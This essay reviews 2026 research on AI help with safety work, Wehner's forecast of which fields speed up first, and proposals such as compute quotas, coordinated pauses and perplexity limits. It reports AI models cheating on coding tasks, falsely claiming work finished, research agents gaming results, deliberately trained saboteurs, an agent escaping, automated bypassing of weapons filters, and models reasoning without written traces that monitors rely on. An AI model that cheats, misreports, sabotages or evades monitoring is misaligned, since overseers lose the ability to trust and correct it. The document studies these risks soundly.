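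Tools for looking inside the models gave mixed results. In one group of models, such a tool raised the success rate for finding a hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. But agents often didn't benefit from a tool even when it revealed the right evidence. They tried a useful tool a few times and went back to chatting, or saw the behaviour and took it for an accident.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes human expertise as a bottleneck in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, so AI help could matter a lot there. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a Google model whose internal activity other software had broken down into 131,072 patterns, called features. For each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job adverts, the agents had to find the feature that best represented it.

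| | Best agent | Feature chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |
| Responds to the concept and not to lookalikes | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Changes what the model writes when researchers strengthen it | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The agents were nearly as good as experts at finding a feature that correlated with a concept, but much worse at finding one that influenced the model's behaviour. They often misread their own measurements. Agents built on more generally capable models also scored higher, so a better interpretability assistant will probably also be better at helping with capabilities research. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that tools for examining a model's internal workings don't yet give agents a clear advantage over studying its behaviour.

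AI has done better on safety work that resembles a contest. Hundreds of people had taken part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters. In February 2026 the company set itself the goal of finding as many ways round them as all the participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

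These studies show that AI can do useful safety work, but none measures how much AI speeds up a safety team's overall work.

### Can people trust safety research done by AI?

An AI with goals of its own could sabotage the research meant to correct its successors. It could recommend a training method with a hidden weakness, or report that a dangerous model had passed its safety tests. Current models already misreport their work, even without intending sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and 29% of the time GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

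The usual reply is that people can check the results, and for the experiments in April and August this reply is quite strong. People can measure whether a training method reduces deception on a hidden test, whatever the motives of the AI that proposed it. Wen and colleagues also found that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have.

Checking can also catch some saboteurs. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined several models. They identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage, and *AuditBench* suggests that concealment makes detection much harder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also reports that Anthropic's automated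 evaluations missed severe misalignment in a version of a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

The August study shows how quickly researchers come to depend on AI to check AI's work. The agents produced 1,601 methods. At an hour each, one person would need 40 working weeks to review them, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 do it. It confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%, and none of those methods became a reported result. However, the agents and their monitor were the same model and may share blind spots. The monitor also relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which will make that kind of check less reliable.

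Bowkis and colleagues think AI-made safety research could mislead people even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Companies train AI on human approval, so the errors that survive tend to be ones that human reviewers don't notice. AI may also make mistakes so unlike human ones that reviewers don't think to look for them. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of an error may be that a company has released a dangerous system.

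The hardest thing to check is the overall judgement that a new system is safe, because it combines many studies that may share a flaw. Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that a system is secretly working against them, and ten AI-written studies each produce a result twice as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. If the studies are independent, the odds of safety rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, and the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one study, which would leave a 33% chance. Every individual result could pass its checks in both cases. Someone still has to judge how much the studies depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that reliably trains AI to do that or lets people verify its answer.

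## Which field speeds up first: a forecast and the proposals built on it

Anthropic's experiments show that AI can already do some safety research, but they don't show whether it will speed up enough of the field in time. In 2026 Jan Wehner, who writes about AI safety, forecast the order in which AI would make areas of AI research progress ten times faster than they do with current tools. Wehner expects most capabilities research to reach that speed before most safety research. Wehner and others have proposed ways to change that order or to slow down AI research as a whole.

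### Ten areas and seven factors

Wehner picked five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means that AI should speed up the area sooner. Averaged over the five areas in each field, the scores are:

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
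| Plenty of papers and code for AI to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little need for compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Little risk of sabotage by an AI with hidden goals | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Strong incentive for companies to automate it | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |

Wehner skimmed papers from each area to rate it, asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own ratings, and combined the two sets, weighting Wehner's ratings to the models' 5 to 3. An area's overall score is the weighted average of its seven factor scores. The last column below shows this score with the weight on compute doubled.

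| Area | Field | Feedback | Little need for compute | Overall | Overall, compute weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) | Capabilities | 7.50 | 6.62 | 7.35 | 7.18 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | Capabilities | 9.12 | 5.25 | 7.09 | 6.67 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.00 | 3.88 | 6.22 | 5.69 |
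| Post-training | Capabilities | 7.38 | 4.38 | 6.21 | 5.80 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 | 6.31 |
| AI control | Safety | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 | 6.06 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 7.50 | 2.12 | 5.37 | 4.64 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors) | Safety | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 | 5.21 |
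| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 | 5.38 |

Four of the five capabilities areas score higher than every safety area. The exception is pre-training algorithms, the methods for the first and usually largest stage of training. Researchers have to test these methods on big training runs, so the supply of chips soon limits how much extra AI labour can help.

### How much depends on the weights

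In the model, capabilities research gains about as much from clear feedback as safety research gains from needing little compute, so the smaller factors have a lot of influence on the result. Doubling the compute weight from 2.5 to 5 shrinks capabilities research's average lead from 1.24 points to 0.14 and moves three safety areas above post-training and data generation, though scaffolding and efficiency stay on top. The safety average pulls ahead only if the compute weight exceeds about 5.4.

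I doubt that compute deserves so much weight. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled even though its researchers had to wait for experiments. Tadepalli would reply that the company had probably bought them more compute.

One reader suspected that the risk of sabotage was the main reason for the conclusion. Wehner replied that it wasn't, and the numbers support this, since removing that factor still leaves a gap of 0.94.

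A bigger problem is that an average lets one strength offset a severe weakness. Alignment theory gets 72% of its score from needing no chips, but that helps little if the AI can't tell a good theory from a bad one. By Amdahl's law, the slow step would limit the overall speedup, so I expect alignment theory to lag even further than its score suggests.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and was very unsure of the weights and scores. The model also leaves out how easily people and AI can divide the work, and whether researchers would move to the areas that speed up. If AI improves enough to speed up every area at almost the same time, the order will matter much less.

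Another reader objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. The forecast covers improvements to current language models but leaves out breakthroughs like the transformer, the 2017 design those models are built on. If capabilities research needed as much insight as safety research, the gap would fall only to 0.86. But a new paradigm would also start without the papers, code and benchmarks that make today's capabilities research easy to automate. Wehner agreed that such a paradigm would make the forecast much less relevant.

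The reader who had asked about sabotage also expected long tasks to slow capabilities research more than safety research. Once AI does week-long tasks well, testing whether a new model is better may take a week. Safety researchers already rely on short substitute tests, because nobody can give an AI enough power to take over and then see what it does. Chen and colleagues had the opposite worry, that the remaining alignment faults would appear only in long runs. Wehner scored the two fields almost equally on task length, which seems reasonable while nobody knows which effect is larger.

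### Must safety research gain more?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies existential risk, analyses the problem in terms of a "safety tax", the extra investment that developers must make to stay safe. In an invented example, a lab needs 30 hours of safety research for every 100 hours of capabilities research. If AI makes safety research four times faster and capabilities research twice as fast, the lab needs 7.5 hours of staff time on safety for every 50 on capabilities, so the tax falls from 30% to 15%. If the speedups are swapped, the tax rises to 60%. A lab with rivals close behind is much more likely to do the necessary safety work when the tax is 15% than when it is 60%.

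Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Weaker systems would struggle to build a power base of their own, and by the time much stronger ones exist, AI will probably have worked out a good deal of alignment theory. In between, AI may be very good at some kinds of research and poor at others, and capabilities research has better metrics than alignment research. Cotton-Barratt therefore shares Wehner's worry about which field AI will automate first, but expects alignment research's disadvantage to be temporary, because an AI that understood a field deeply enough could judge work in it without a simple score.

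One reader was less confident that this kind of judgement would develop by itself. The reader estimated a 30% or 40% chance that a superintelligence trying to do what people wanted would be good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophic mistake if its developers made no special effort to make it so.

A critic asked Paul Christiano why AI assistance would help if it also sped up the development of something misaligned. Christiano replied that future AI could automate both his job and those of capabilities researchers. His argument did not require AI to be more useful for alignment than for capabilities research. He thought people could reasonably want an aligned AI to accelerate good work at the same rate as dangerous work.

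In the first section's model, equal speedups leave the amount of safety research unchanged, so Christiano is right about research, but legislators still have less time. The critic also asks why things should improve if nobody plans for it. That question is harder to answer because the speedups may not be equal, and Wehner's forecast is a reason to expect that they won't be. OpenAI is relying on something like Christiano's view. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as part of the company's first goal.

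### Skills that both fields lack

Developers could try to improve the AI skills that alignment research needs before the ones that make AI dangerous. Greenblatt and a co-author, Stastny, favour this. They want AI to be able to take over safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones, and they accept that the effort might speed up AI progress somewhat.

The 2026 essay cited earlier for its argument about messy judgement, in the discussion of cyborg tools, calls this a bad bet. Its author finds that AI is bad at capabilities research and alignment research for largely the same reasons. Training on narrow skills also tends to improve other skills. Models trained on logic puzzles have improved on unrelated maths tests, and chain-of-thought prompting led to reasoning models.

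Some people reply that outsiders are unlikely to speed up capabilities research, because labs have already spent billions looking for easy improvements. The author points out that this fits badly with these people's other claim, that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because labs neglect it. If conceptual reasoning is useful in both safety and capabilities research, an easy way to improve it is an easy improvement for both.

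The essay also argues that the main obstacle may be trust rather than skill. More capable models will probably acquire the skill anyway, but people would still have to trust an AI before handing alignment research over to it. I find this persuasive, given how often Anthropic's research agents cheated.

But the effort can still be useful despite some overlap. If a technique makes safety research 20% faster and capabilities research 10% faster, safety researchers finish 9% more work before dangerous AI arrives, but everyone has 9% less calendar time. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safety relies on laws and public debate. The author doesn't claim to know that such work does more harm than good, and would reconsider if someone improved a narrow skill by a method that didn't carry over to other skills.

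### A month's head start and a share of the chips

Wehner suggests that a lab could reserve each new model for safety research during its first month. Suppose a new model comes every six months and makes research 25% faster than the last one did. A month's wait would lower capabilities researchers' average speed by about 3%, so safety researchers would finish about 3% more work in time. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the gain would be 9%.

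The wait would therefore be a small burden on a lab at first, but it would also achieve little, because capabilities researchers would carry on with the previous model, much as OpenAI's researchers moved their computing elsewhere when the company restricted Astra. Managers would also have to decide whether debugging a shared training system counts as safety work. And the lab knows least about a new model in its first month, which makes that a bad time to rely on it for safety research. No leading lab has publicly adopted the idea. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general staff use for a day, but it did so to run tests.

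Wehner also wants companies to commit a fixed share of their compute to automated safety research. Suppose a lab starts from Gan's split, with 50% of its compute for capabilities research and 5% for safety, and moves another 5% from capabilities to safety. By Greenblatt's formula, capabilities research slows by about 5%. The gain for safety depends on what the compute buys:

| What doubling safety's compute does | Speed of safety research | Safety work done in time, compared with 10 years |
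|---|---|---|
| Adds experiments in a field that needs few (exponent 0.2) | 1.15 times | 12.0 |
| Adds experiments in a field that needs as many as capabilities research (exponent 0.45) | 1.37 times | 14.3 |
| Doubles both experiments and AI labour | 2 times at most | 21.0 at most |

The proposal in the last row becomes more relevant as agents do more of the research, because the researchers then run on compute, as their experiments do. Of the proposals that one lab can carry out alone, this one seems to me to offer the most benefit for the effort. Its weakness is that it depends on how work is labelled. Work on human feedback is alignment research but also improves products, so a lab could meet its quota with work it would have done anyway.

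A promise of this kind can also lapse. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence alignment, but disbanded the team less than a year later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes figures on how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. Such checks would make a quota enforceable, but publishing the division doesn't commit the company to keeping it.

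### Making safety easier to measure

Wehner is most enthusiastic about building tools that automate safety research, because the attempt will reveal problems and give other people something to build on. Safety researchers could turn vague problems into measurable ones by training small models with known faults, or by running contests between an AI that attacks and a system that monitors it. They could also publish failed experiments, working notes and recordings of discussions for AI to learn from. Ben West, a commenter, pointed out that control research can use large numbers of mediocre examples, such as code with a crudely hidden flaw, whereas mediocre ideas for pre-training are of little use even in large numbers.

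Better measurement would have to improve safety's feedback a great deal to reverse the forecast by itself. Safety's average score for feedback would have to rise from 3.4 to 7.7, slightly above the capabilities average, to close the gap.

The problem that Anthropic's agents almost solved in April shows that a good scoring method can help agents make progress on a single question. But scores can also mislead. In the August study, agents improved results on one test but not on others. The tools may also help capabilities research. Even so, this proposal has been the most widely adopted. Inspect, Petri and *AuditBench* are examples, and Thinking Machines' grants fund similar work.

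### Limiting one dangerous skill

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a plan to restrict only the most dangerous abilities. The plan focuses mainly on AI that can do AI research, because this ability could turn a controllable system into a superintelligence before anyone has time to respond. Only an international project would be allowed to carry out training runs that both exceed a set amount of computing and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies.

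Companies could train other large models with a permit and oversight. A looser version would require no permit but would ban the dangerous skill by law. Governments would use grants, prizes and guaranteed purchases to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis and negotiating agreements. These tools could help officials keep up, which would address the shortage of calendar time that faster safety research does not.

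Forethought thinks the rule would be enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test models during training or work inside the companies, and violators could face prison. Forethought compares the offence to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. It also argues that companies would have little reason to cheat, because they could still make large profits from AI that can't do AI research.

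I doubt that last claim, because coding is among the most valuable things AI does and AI research is largely coding. A reader also asked where the line would be and whether anyone had drawn it. Forethought itself worries that third parties could fine-tune a permitted model to add a forbidden skill, and Athanor's agents have shown how cheap fine-tuning can be.

The ban would also harm safety research. The agents in Anthropic's alignment experiments were useful because they could design and run machine learning experiments, so outside the international project, the ban would remove the best automated safety researchers along with the automated capabilities researchers. No government has adopted the proposal, and its author doesn't plan to develop it further. Claude Fable 5's filter against frontier AI development is a small private version of the ban, but Anthropic doesn't apply the filter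 to its own research.

### Slowing down together

The remaining proposals would slow capabilities research directly, giving both legislators and safety researchers more time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

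In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither side defected. Faster research makes defection more tempting. If research moved twice as fast, a lab that worked secretly through a six-month pause would make what used to be a year's worth of progress.

Anthropic admits that verifying a pause is hard, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. An agreement would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The company cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that states can verify complex agreements, but notes that the verification systems took decades to build. It says a lab could pause alone immediately, but this would mostly change which lab leads.

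Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported in July that employees of the leading labs, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The mutual pause that Anthropic described hasn't happened, and labs have so far paused only separately. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, after another agent escaped.

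### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on these limits, revise them over time, and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The paper suggests perplexity as the measure, which Jakub Pachocki had proposed a week earlier along with OpenAI's own scores.

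Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pre-training. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. Then

loss = the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so a limit would be a floor that labs agree not to go below until they can monitor their models well enough.

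This has advantages over a limit on compute, which gets weaker as better algorithms achieve more with the same chips. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Ajeya Cotra welcomed OpenAI's figures and called perplexity a natural basis for limits.

Comparing labs' scores is difficult, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on how a developer splits text into tokens and on its training data. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their perplexities are e² ≈ 7.4 and e^2.5 ≈ 12.2. Measuring loss per character would correct for differences in tokenization, but not in training data.

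More seriously, perplexity doesn't reflect anything done after pre-training. OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because most of the company's progress came from later stages. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model with more pre-training, but allowed o3.

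Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a limit on loss would give labs a reason to do more of that training, which has its own alignment problems. Labs could also spend the time before the next limit finding better training methods.

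Wehner's forecast strengthens Kaplan's objection. Perplexity measures progress in pre-training, and pre-training algorithms are the capabilities area that AI is likely to speed up last. A limit on perplexity alone would leave labs free to work on agent scaffolding and post-training, where Wehner expects AI help to matter sooner. Pachocki, however, proposed combining loss with other measurements.

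OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because both companies gave up valuable information by publishing their curves, and nobody can set a shared limit without such figures. But neither company has adopted a numerical limit.

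In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that perplexity misses. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those in aviation, an aspiration and is still writing the framework. Until a regulator or a binding agreement requires such a document, each lab will decide for itself whether its safety case is good enough to continue a run.
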